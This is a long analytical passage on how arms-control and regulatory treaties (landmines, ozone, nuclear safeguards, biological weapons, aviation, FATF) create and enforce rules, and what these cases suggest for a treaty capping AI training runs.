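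Sagan and Valentino later asked survey respondents about an imaginary war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city could end the fighting and spare 20,000 American soldiers. Close to 60 per cent approved of the strike even when it would kill two million Iranian civilians.

The survey results are a problem for Tannenwald's account, in which public opposition restrained Eisenhower. If the public can change its mind when a weapon looks useful, a president in a desperate war may face less resistance than the long record of non-use suggests. The survey evidence is limited, though, because respondents don't have to make a president's decision and give up nothing by approving of an imaginary attack.

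However, the worry about precedent is a reason to expect restraint to last. Someone who thinks "if we use one, others will" treats non-use as a convention that each side keeps because the others do, as armies did with some of the laws of war. Such a convention is weaker than a taboo because it depends on what rivals are likely to do, but it can still restrain governments.

Surveys can also overstate how sincerely people hold a norm. *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* (Blair, Chu and Schwartz, 2022) distinguishes people who really oppose such weapons from those who only say they do. In one sense the second group is also evidence for the norm, since people have little reason to hide an opinion that others find acceptable.

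### Landmines and the states that left

Landmines were harder to ban than gas shells had been in 1899, because armies had used them for over a century. United Nations talks in the mid-1990s produced only modest limits, since every state had to agree. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, therefore invited governments in October 1996 to return to Ottawa fourteen months later and sign a complete ban. Campaign groups and a coalition of small and middle powers wrote the treaty without waiting for the countries with the largest armies. In December 1997, 122 states signed it, and it entered into force in March 1999.

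Parties to the Ottawa Treaty promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines under any circumstances. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. The treaty seems to have changed what governments did, since it is hard to believe they would have destroyed so many usable weapons without it.

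The United States, China and Russia never joined the landmine ban. Global Rift reports that even the main holdouts largely avoided using the mines for years, which suggests that the norm also influenced countries outside the treaty. The United States, for example, hardly used them in its long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. But mines may also have been of little use against insurgents, and countries outside the treaty faced no severe test of their restraint until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

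Russia has since used anti-personnel mines extensively. In November 2024, the United States agreed to supply them to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty banning them. Ukraine now claims to have "suspended" the treaty until the war ends. Canada, the UN and legal experts reply that the treaty does not allow this. A party may withdraw with six months' notice. But the drafters evidently foresaw that governments would most want to leave the ban during a war, when it matters most, so a party that is at war when the notice runs out remains bound until the fighting stops.

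States that were still at peace could leave the Ottawa Convention, and five of Russia's neighbours did. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended withdrawal, citing the threat from Russia. The three Baltic states left at the end of 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February, according to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*. That leaves 162 parties.

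They are now acting on it. Poland intends to produce mines again. *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, October 2026) criticised a government plan that would give Finland about as many mines as it had destroyed to comply with the treaty. *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (Euronews, November 2026) reported that Europe was planning for anti-personnel mines again after decades of prohibition. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and at least 84 per cent of them were civilians.

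The five governments still took the treaty seriously enough to give notice, wait for it to expire and explain themselves. TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty* reports that the four defence ministers promised to go on protecting civilians under the laws of war, and that Estonia's added that his country had no current plans to use mines. This suggests that the norm of keeping agreements survived and that these governments still expected criticism for returning to mines, even though they no longer accepted the ban itself.

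Their reasons were largely about reciprocity. The speaker of Lithuania's parliament said that the enemy was not bound by any conventions. A Polish lawmaker, Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, argued that a war would bring mines to Polish soil anyway, and the only question was whether all of them would be Russian. She also claimed that Ukraine had used almost three million anti-personnel mines to slow the invasion. If this politician's figure is even roughly right, Ukraine, a party to the ban, broke it on a very large scale as soon as it needed the mines.

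None of the five was among the treaty's first parties. Lithuania joined in 2003, Estonia in 2004 and Latvia in 2005, while Finland and Poland waited until 2012, when most European governments thought a war with Russia was unlikely. This looks partly like screening, since states joined when mines seemed to be worth little to them. But Finland also destroyed about a million mines that it later wanted to replace, so the treaty did change its conduct for more than a decade, until the threat grew.

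So far, only states near Russia have withdrawn, and most parties have no comparable enemy. A more cautious reading than collapse is that the norm still holds where mines have little military value and is weak where they have great value. A withdrawal by a state that faces no such threat would be much stronger evidence that the norm has collapsed.

The Geneva Protocol might have survived this kind of pressure better, because many of its parties could retaliate if an enemy used gas first. Under a similar rule for mines, Poland could have stayed in the treaty and kept a stockpile in case Russia attacked. But then few states would have destroyed their stocks, and the ban would have achieved much less. Negotiators of an AI training cap would face the same choice. If they let parties exceed the cap whenever a non-party did, the treaty might last longer, but every laboratory would have a reason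 to stay ready to exceed it.

### How a treaty rule comes to bind outsiders

Non-parties may avoid a weapon because they fear criticism, but a treaty rule binds them legally only if it has also become custom. In Conclusion 11 of its 2018 text on custom, the International Law Commission, a body of lawyers that advises the UN General Assembly, says that a treaty rule can record an existing custom, complete an emerging one or give rise to a new one. A government hoping to create a norm by treaty would need the third. The Commission adds that a rule does not become custom merely because it appears in many treaties.

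The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, showed how difficult the third route is in its North Sea Continental Shelf judgment of 1969. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany along a line equally distant from each country's coast, as a 1958 convention provided. West Germany had signed the convention but never ratified it. Its coast curves inwards, so the method would have given it a small share. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the rule had become custom and therefore applied anyway. The court disagreed by eleven votes to six. Its reasoning amounts to a test with four parts:

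1. **The rule has to be suitable as general law.** The convention required equal distance only if the states could not agree and no special circumstances applied, and it allowed reservations to the rule. A rule with so many ways out was a poor candidate.
2. **Participation in the treaty should be wide and representative.** It should include the states whose interests the rule particularly affects.
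3. **Practice has to be extensive and virtually uniform.** This again includes the practice of the states most affected.
4. **States have to act from a sense of legal duty.** The court considered about fifteen boundaries that followed the method, but over half the states concerned were parties or soon became parties, so they might simply have been applying the convention. The others might have found the method convenient.

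The ban on gas passes this test much better than the ban on landmines. Nonproliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* explains that states renewed their commitment to the Geneva Protocol after each violation, until its ban became customary law binding every state in any kind of war. Many states have joined the landmine ban, but the United States, Russia and China, which are among the states it affects most, have never accepted it.

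The fourth part gets harder to prove as more states join a treaty. The American lawyer Richard Baxter described this problem, now known as Baxter's paradox, in lectures in 1970. A party may obey only because it joined, so the best evidence of custom comes from non-parties, and each new member leaves fewer of them. Only four states were outside the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2023. If South Sudan, one of the four, doesn't use gas, that might be because it feels a legal duty or only because it has no gas.

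Lawyers can partly avoid the paradox by looking at what a treaty's parties demand of states outside it. In August 2013, a gas attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It had joined the Geneva Protocol, but that treaty was written for wars between states. Many governments nevertheless condemned the attack as illegal, which makes sense only if they thought the ban on gas applied beyond the terms of the two treaties.

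The landmine withdrawals are evidence in the other direction. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty is still bound by any customary law with the same content. If the ban on mines were already customary law, the five states would have gained no right to use mines by leaving. Their governments evidently believed they would gain that right, so they must have thought the ban bound only parties to the treaty. Their withdrawal therefore reduces the number of parties and weakens the case that the ban binds non-parties.

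Nuclear weapons show that even a long and nearly perfect practice of non-use may not create customary law. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice declined to find a custom that specifically banned their use, although nobody had used them for half a century. Several states had relied on nuclear deterrence throughout that time, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that using the weapons was illegal. Non-use may be among the strongest norms in world politics and still not be a rule of customary law.

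A training cap would probably struggle to become custom for similar reasons. The states most affected would be the few that can train frontier models, so wide support from other governments would count for little if either the United States or China refused to join. A cap with broad military exemptions might also fail the first part of the test, as the seabed rule did. Companies cannot create custom by themselves, so if a laboratory stayed below the cap, that would count only if its government required it or at least made clear that it thought the law required it.

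## How treaty bodies make rules after signature

A cap on AI training written for one generation of chips might be out of date before enough states had ratified it, whereas a ban on gas shells can keep the same wording for a century. Customary law usually forms too slowly to help, and an ordinary amendment binds only the states that accept it. Treaties on changing technologies therefore often set an aim in a brief text and leave much of the detailed rule-making to a treaty body they create, such as a conference of the parties, a technical panel or an inspectorate. Because the parties agreed to the procedure in advance, the resulting rules can bind them without a new treaty.

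Suppose Arden and Belmore, the two imaginary states, ratify a treaty that forbids "dangerously large" training runs and requires a joint commission to set the limit each year. Companies send the commission reports, and engineers help it interpret the figures. Besides setting the limit, the commission writes a reporting form and, over time, decides unusual cases, such as a model that a company trains further three months after its first run. After a few years, regulators in both countries may classify runs the same way out of habit, though they had no shared practice when their governments signed.

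The commission could also fail if each side vetoes every proposal, if Belmore sends false reports that nobody can check, or if the commission sets a limit that Belmore says the treaty never authorised.

### The ozone treaties

In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Some governments acted long before there was a treaty. The United States and Sweden moved to ban CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, and Canada and Norway soon did the same. The European Community limited its production capacity in 1980.

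The parties to the Vienna Convention of March 1985 promised to co-operate on research and to take "appropriate measures", but the convention set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. It also set up a conference that could adopt further treaties under it, called protocols. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. States signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, a year before the Vienna Convention itself entered into force.

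The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* required developed countries to cut their consumption of the main CFCs to half its 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. Nobody could measure every leak from every refrigerator, so the negotiators defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported 20 and exported 30 had consumed 90. From 1993, a country could no longer subtract exports to countries outside the treaty, so if the 30 tonnes went to one of them, its consumption was 120. This gave exporters a reason to prefer customers in member countries.

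Article 2 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, in its current wording, sets out how the parties can tighten these limits:

1. Panels of scientists and engineers assess the evidence at least every four years.
2. The secretariat circulates any proposed change at least six months before the parties meet.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
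4. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, normally six months after official notice.

These changes are called adjustments. In practice the parties have adopted them by consensus, but a government that objects knows the others could outvote it. The table shows how quickly the limits on the main CFCs changed for developed countries.

| Agreement | Limit on the main CFCs | In force from |
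|---|---|---|
| Vienna, March 1985 | None | September 1988 |
| Montreal, September 1987 | 1986 level, falling to half by the end of the 1990s | January 1989 |
| London adjustment, June 1990 | Zero from 2000 | March 1991 |
| Copenhagen adjustment, November 1992 | A quarter of the 1986 level from 1994, zero from 1996 | September 1993 |

Developing countries had until 2010 to reach zero. *Lessons for COP30* (Jenish, 2025) reports that the protocol has phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances worldwide.

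The panels probably mattered as much as the voting rule. Many of the engineers on the technology panel worked for companies that used CFCs, so they could tell delegates which uses already had substitutes. The parties could then set a date for phasing out CFCs and exempt the few uses they agreed were essential. If they had adopted a general ban in 1987, they would have had to guess which uses could be replaced.

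The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten controls on a listed chemical without a new round of ratification, but adding a new group of chemicals takes an amendment, which states have to ratify. The parties agreed in 2016 to control hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate, and the United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022. If an AI treaty allowed its governing body to lower a limit on computation, but laboratories found another way to make models more capable, controlling that method could also require an amendment.

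Some states also missed their deadlines. Russia warned in 1995 that it could not stop making CFCs on time. A committee of the parties recommended helping Russia but restricting its exports. Russia closed its factories with foreign money and ended production in 2000. In 2018, scientists who sample the air reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the findings became public. Scientists could detect the cheating without any government admitting it, because the chemical was in the air. A secret AI training run uses a lot of electricity but leaves no such trace in the atmosphere.

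### Voluntary cuts or changed incentives

Downs and colleagues pointed out that most of the early cuts in CFCs came before ratification. The economists Sandler and Murdoch (1994) took this argument further in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, concluding that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

Their test starts from what governments would do without a treaty. The ozone layer protects everyone, so each government would cut emissions only as far as the benefit to its own country justified, given what the others were doing. Richer countries can afford more protection, so they would cut more. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, found roughly this pattern in the late 1980s. Once they allowed for differences in how much countries seemed to value the ozone layer, the cuts rose with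 national income. In the 1994 paper, the same method showed that states did not follow this pattern under a European treaty on sulphur, which falls mostly on some countries and not others.

The CFC result depends heavily on the data. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that many of the emission figures were estimates used to fill gaps in the record. These estimates overstated the cuts compared with the figures that countries reported to the UN's environment programme, and the estimation method seems to have created part of the link with income. Using the reported figures, Wagner rejected the pattern that Murdoch and Sandler had found. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments could only have responded to the information available at the time, which was the older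 data. This is a fair point about other countries' emissions, but a government presumably had better information about its own. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared emissions with and without co-operation and concluded that the protocol had a real effect.

The economist Scott Barrett gave the best-known explanation of how the Montreal Protocol could have changed states' behavior. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he argued that its trade restrictions changed states' incentives. The protocol banned parties from importing CFCs from non-parties starting in 1990 and from exporting CFCs to them starting in 1993. Further rules covered products that contained CFCs.

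Suppose joining costs Arden 6 more than it gains from its own cuts, because its refrigerators become more expensive. If staying out costs nothing, Arden stays out and still benefits from everyone else's cuts. Now suppose that staying out costs Arden 0.1 in lost trade for every state that joins. With 40 parties, Arden loses 4 by staying out, which is less than the 6 it would lose by joining, so it stays out. With 80 parties, it loses 8 by staying out, so it joins. The tipping point is 60 parties, where either choice costs Arden 6.

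Trade restrictions can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a coordination problem, like choosing an incident format, where each state does best by doing what most others do. They work only if the treaty starts with enough members. The Montreal Protocol could not enter into force until at least eleven states, accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 CFC consumption, had ratified it. Non-parties could be exempted from the restrictions if they supplied data showing that they met the limits, so the restrictions penalized states that kept producing CFCs.

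It is hard to say how much of the protocol's success came from trade restrictions, since the parties also paid states to join. In 1990 they created a fund to help developing countries replace CFCs and promised to enlarge it if China and India joined, which both did within about two years. Barrett considers both measures important.

Murdoch and Sandler studied cuts made before the import ban, while Barrett's argument is mostly about what happened afterwards. Both could be right, since the first protocol may have required little more than many governments were already willing to do, and the conference it created then led them to go much further. Cheaper substitutes helped, and some would have appeared without a treaty, but companies had far more reason to look for them once governments had set a date for a complete phase-out.

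### Nuclear inspectors and what they may look for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose founding statute came into force in 1957, was inspecting nuclear sites before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. Its Board of Governors, a committee of member states, approved the first ad hoc inspection arrangements in 1959, according to the IAEA. In January 1961 the board adopted a general system of accounts and inspections, which the agency calls "safeguards" and sets out in *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961). The board extended the system to large reactors in 1964, and PNNL's *Legal Foundations of Safeguards* dates the next version to 1965–68. Safeguards applied to particular reactors and materials, often because a supplier had insisted on them.

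The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, has only eleven articles. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The treaty left the details of those safeguards to agreements between each state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). After the treaty entered into force in 1970, a committee of the IAEA's Board wrote a model agreement. The Board approved it in 1971, and the first comprehensive agreements took effect in 1972. The agency's inspectors already had more than a decade of experience.

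At its simplest, the work of IAEA inspectors is accounting for nuclear material. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 200 and ships 150, it should have 550 left. If inspectors measure 548, someone has to explain the missing 2 kilograms. The IAEA judges how serious a loss would be by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a bomb. For weapons-grade uranium it sets this at 25 kilograms, a number that is not in the treaty.

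The inspection system works only for material that a state has declared. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) recounts that after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, people began to ask whether inspectors would have noticed misuse of the reactor in time. Ten years later, after the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had built a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, reports that Iraq may have been less than a year from its first test. Inspectors had visited Iraq's main nuclear site regularly but had looked only in the declared buildings.

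The Board responded by reinterpreting its existing rules, without any state ratifying anything new. Between 1991 and 1993 it affirmed that inspectors must check whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct, which means looking for nuclear material that the state has not mentioned.

Lawyers still disagree about whether the Board had this power. The model agreement covers "all" nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, argued in Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the agency always had authority over undeclared material and that the narrower view was a mistake. Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014) calls her argument revisionist. It says officials and states understood the agreements differently for their first two decades, and it welcomes many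 states' continuing doubts about her view. The wording allows Rockwood's reading, but the practice of those two decades counts against it, at least if practice after signature shows what the parties meant.

The agency tested its wider authority almost immediately. In 1993 it asked to inspect two undeclared sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision, but announced its withdrawal again in 2003.

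The IAEA did need new consent from states to gain wider rights of access. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) documents in detail how a committee negotiated the Additional Protocol in 1996 and 1997. States that accept it declare more of their nuclear industry and let inspectors into more places at short notice. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements, and 144 of them also had Additional Protocols in force (IAEA, 2025). The other 47 were not bound by the stronger rules, 28 years after the Board approved them. By contrast, the ozone conference could have bound all its members to a tighter limit in about a year.

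A smaller change took a similar course. Since 1971, states with little or no nuclear material had been able to suspend most of their obligations. In 2005 the IAEA's Board decided this was a weakness and rewrote the standard text, but it could not force states to adopt it. The IAEA stopped issuing its yearly conclusion on compliance for states that kept the old text. Fifteen still had it at the end of 2024, so withholding the conclusion seems to have persuaded most states to switch, though slowly.

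An inspectorate cannot verify a state's compliance when the state shuts it out, as Iran has done. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again in February 2026. Inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr power plant. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* said the UN nuclear agency reported in November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far below weapons grade. Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reported that Iran said it could not discuss inspections while under threat of attack, but remained committed to its safeguards obligations. TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* quoted a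 senior lawmaker as saying that parliament had bills ready for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The IAEA's Board could reach decisions about Iran despite a determined minority because it can vote. In June 2026 it passed a resolution by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions (IAEA, 2026), and in September it referred Iran to the Security Council. The treaty's own parties, who meet every five years or so, work by consensus, so a single state can block them. In 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Diplomats told Arms Control Today that the United States insisted on criticising Iran in the text and that Iran refused (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026).

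### Whether the nuclear treaty slowed proliferation

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. Sceptics such as the political scientist Richard Betts think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an effect of this restraint rather than its cause, because states joined when they had no plans for a bomb.

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the two in 2016. They estimated each state's likelihood of ratifying the treaty in a given year from its known circumstances. They then matched parties with similar non-parties, much as Simmons and Hopkins did with the IMF. In the matched data, a non-party had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in any year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a party.

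The gap is larger than it may look, because the risk accumulates. If these chances stayed the same for ten years, the probability that a non-party would start a weapons programme would be

1 − (1 − 0.0665)¹⁰ ≈ 50 per cent,

while the figure for a party would be about 11 per cent.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls this the most credible estimate so far but expresses doubt that statistics can settle the question. Of 13 earlier quantitative studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link. Weapons programmes are secret, so researchers disagree about when some began. Few states have built a bomb, so reclassifying one or two can change a result. A state that wants a bomb also has good reason to look like one that does not. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences between states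 would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, but nobody can measure those differences.

Inspections plausibly gave the treaty some effect. No state has built nuclear weapons while a party under safeguards. North Korea left first and tested its first weapon three years later. A new government with nuclear ambitions may also inherit a treaty it would not have joined, and expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. But inspectors have missed things since 1991, and they largely overlooked a Syrian reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007.

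### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also followed an existing practice. In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States began destroying its stocks. Negotiators then quickly agreed on a treaty banning the development, production and possession of biological weapons. It entered into force in 1975.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body. It forbids germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification, but does not specify those types or quantities. Parties can consult one another about suspected violations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

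The Soviet Union helped write the convention, joined it and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme. From about 1973 it hid much of the work inside a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site, and Russia admitted the cause only in 1992.

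Former Soviet scientists have said they assumed that the Americans were also continuing in secret. Nixon's decision had not convinced the Soviet Union, and the convention gave neither country a way to prove its good faith. Arden and Belmore are in almost exactly the same position in the first example of their treaty, where a clear promise changed nothing because neither side believed the other.

Without a body to interpret a treaty, each party partly decides for itself what the text means. In 2001, *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. The American government considered this defensive because it needed to know how the weapon would work. Other states might well have reached a different conclusion about the same device in another country's laboratory. An AI treaty that allowed "defensive" research on dangerous models would raise similar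 disputes.

The parties have tried to fill the gap. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year, but for a long time most did not. Negotiations on inspections began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspectors would not catch cheats but might expose the secrets of its companies and defence laboratories. The objection had some force, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax. In 2006 the parties gave the convention a support office with a staff of three.

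The Biological Weapons Convention has still had some effect. Since it entered into force, no government has openly claimed the right to have biological weapons, and the Soviet Union's elaborate concealment of its program suggests that it expected condemnation. Parties seem to agree that such weapons are unacceptable, but they agree much less on what counts as a violation or how to decide whether one has occurred. The ozone conference and the nuclear inspectors have supplied norms of this kind for their own treaties.

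### Aviation standards and the right to differ

Pilots who cross borders need the same signals, maps and radio procedures everywhere. Fifty-two states signed the Chicago Convention in 1944, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Aviation already had some common practice, since a commission under a 1919 treaty had been issuing technical rules for more than twenty years.

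ICAO's Council, which the member states elect, adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. It adopted the first in 1948, a year after the convention entered into force. A standard takes effect unless a majority of the member states object within a set period, usually three months. Silence therefore counts as acceptance, which reverses the usual rule for treaties.

A state that cannot or will not follow a standard has to "file a difference", which means telling ICAO how its own practice differs. ICAO then tells the other states. The main exception is the high seas, where ICAO's rules of the air apply to all aircraft.

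In 2003, ICAO required pilots on international routes to speak English to a certain level by 2008. Many states missed the deadline, and ICAO's members agreed to allow them until 2011 if they published their plans. When a state reports that it needs more time, airlines and regulators elsewhere know what to expect from its crews and can take precautions.

A country that files differences and falls too far behind may find that its airlines cannot fly where they want, because other states must recognise its licences and airworthiness certificates only if these meet the minimum standards. Since 1992, the United States has judged whether other countries supervise their airlines properly and has limited new services from those that fail. ICAO also audits its members. The filing procedure is less reliable when governments do not report their differences, which has been a persistent problem.

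This model suits problems in which everyone gains from a common standard. The Soviet Union stayed out of ICAO until 1970, and the system developed without it. For AI, it might work well for incident reports or test methods, because a laboratory can still read Belmore's reports if Belmore has explained where its format differs. It would be useless for a training cap, because a government could exempt itself by filing a difference saying that it intended to train larger models.

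### How long the rules took, and what helped

The successful treaty bodies wrote their first detailed rules within about five years of their regimes' founding texts, but later corrections took much longer where states had to consent again.

| Regime | Practice before the main treaty | Time to detailed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | National bans on spray cans from 1978 | 2 years from the Vienna Convention to the first limits, 5 to an agreed phase-out and 11 to zero in developed countries |
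| Nuclear safeguards | Inspections from about 1960 | 3 years from the treaty to the model agreement, 29 to the Additional Protocol |
| Biological weapons | American renunciation in 1969 | No inspection rules after 54 years |
| Aviation | Technical rules under the 1919 treaty | 4 years from the Chicago Convention to the first standards |

All four treaties, including the one that failed to produce detailed rules, had some earlier practice to build on, but the kind of practice differed. Nixon's renunciation showed that a great power could do without biological weapons, but it gave nobody experience of checking whether another state had done the same. The IAEA's early inspectors had already practised the routine that the Non-Proliferation Treaty later required. For an AI treaty, a few years of joint testing or mutual visits to data centres might therefore be more useful than one government's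 declaration that it had stopped training larger models.

The three working bodies could also make decisions over some members' objections. Consensus can produce rules when everyone wants them, as it did for ozone, but it probably helps if dissenters know they could lose a vote. This is difficult to arrange between two rival powers, because any disagreement in a commission of two ends in a tie. Arden and Belmore would have to agree in advance on a tiebreaker, such as a technical panel or a limit that tightens automatically unless both vote to stop it.

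Staying outside also had drawbacks. States outside the ozone treaty lost trade, states without safeguards found it harder to buy nuclear technology, and airlines from countries with poor standards risked losing routes. But a state that stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention lost very little.

Reliable information seems to matter most for rules that states are tempted to break. Scientists could detect CFCs in the air, and inspectors could weigh uranium, though neither method caught everything. The Biological Weapons Convention had nothing comparable. The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate, which suggests that the biological convention's difficulty was not simply that it dealt with weapons. Aviation needed less information because a country gains little by secretly ignoring standard radio procedures. But four or five famous treaties are too few to show which of these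 conditions is essential, and governments may have accepted strong treaty bodies only where they already wanted them to work.

The ozone conference only tightened CFC limits towards zero, whereas governments would probably want an AI body to relax a training cap once research had made larger models safe. Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for allowing more development. He warns that companies would put great effort into meeting the letter of those conditions, and that governments might not share the organisation's view of the risks. An ozone delegate who doubted the scientists could wait for the next assessment, but an AI body that relaxed the cap too early might have no chance to correct the mistake.

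It would also have less time. In the earlier example, the largest training runs tripled in size every year. At that rate, they would be 27 times larger after the three years the IAEA needed for its model agreement, and 243 times larger after the five years the ozone parties needed to agree on a phase-out. The treaty could avoid part of this delay by including a temporary limit in its own text. The Montreal Protocol did this with a freeze at 1986 levels, which began about six months after the protocol entered into force.

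## International rules made without a treaty

About seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) issued its first rules against the financing of terrorism. It could act quickly partly because it had no treaty to amend. The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. Its standards, called Recommendations, have no force in international law, yet more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow them, according to RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud*. The Chemical Weapons Convention has fewer members, although the FATF figure includes territories such as the Cayman Islands that are not states. If rules can spread this far without a treaty, negotiating one for AI might be an unnecessary delay.

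### How banks enforce FATF's rules

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began as a way to spread American law. In the 1980s the United States outlawed money laundering, the disguising of the proceeds of crime. The political scientist Julia Morse said in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center that American officials soon saw that acting alone let criminals use banks elsewhere and left American banks paying for checks that their foreign competitors avoided.

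FATF has no inspectors in banks. Members review one another's laws and regulators, in a process that Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, describe in detail:

1. A team of about five experts from other countries studies the laws of the country under review and then visits it for about ten working days.
2. The team drafts a report and argues over it with the government. At least 27 weeks pass between the visit and the final discussion.
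3. The members discuss the report at a plenary meeting, which has the last word on its contents.
4. If the country has serious weaknesses and does not fix them in time, FATF can put it on one of two public lists, which it updates every February, June and October.

The "grey list" is for countries that have promised to fix their weaknesses by an agreed date (FATF, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026). The "black list" is for countries that FATF considers high-risk, which in February 2026 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar (FATF, 2026). FATF asks its members to take measures against some blacklisted countries, but grey-listing carries no formal penalty.

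Private banks impose the penalty for being grey-listed. If a factory owner in a newly grey-listed country buys a machine from abroad in dollars, her bank has to send the payment through a larger bank with access to the American payment system. Because of FATF's list, the larger bank's software raises the risk score of everyone in her country, so a clerk asks who owns the factory and what the machine is for. The larger bank earns only a small fee on the payment, but regulators can fine it heavily for handling criminal money. Standard Chartered, for example, had to pay 1.1 billion dollars for failures over money laundering and sanctions. The larger bank may therefore stop dealing with her bank.

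Banks in listed countries then lobby their own governments for stricter regulation, which banks seldom do. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad also pushed for reform.

### What the lists changed

Morse's book *The Bankers' Blacklist* examines whether FATF's lists led governments to pass strong laws against financing terrorism. Fewer than ten countries had made financing terrorism a crime in 2001. About 20 had a strong law against it by 2009, and more than 100 did about six years later. FATF started its present system of lists in February 2010, so the timing is consistent with the lists having led to the increase.

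Comparing listed and unlisted countries is more informative. In 2009, about 20 per cent of the countries that FATF never listed had a strong law, and none of those it later listed did. Five years after being listed, almost every listed country had one, compared with only about 25 per cent of unlisted countries. Morse found that listed countries were eight times as likely as unlisted ones to adopt such a law. Germany and Brazil, which were not listed, took longer to adopt one than some listed countries.

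In the earlier example of 100 states, screening made the parties look good because the best performers joined. FATF lists weak performers, so it is harder to attribute these results to reforms the countries would have made anyway.

The same laws also allow a rough comparison with a treaty. A 1999 United Nations convention required its parties to make financing terrorism a crime, and most states had joined it by 2009. The Security Council had imposed a similar duty on every state in 2001. Neither led to many strong laws before FATF began publishing its lists. FATF's Recommendations refer countries to the convention for the definition of the offence, so in this case a body without legal authority got governments to act on a treaty's wording.

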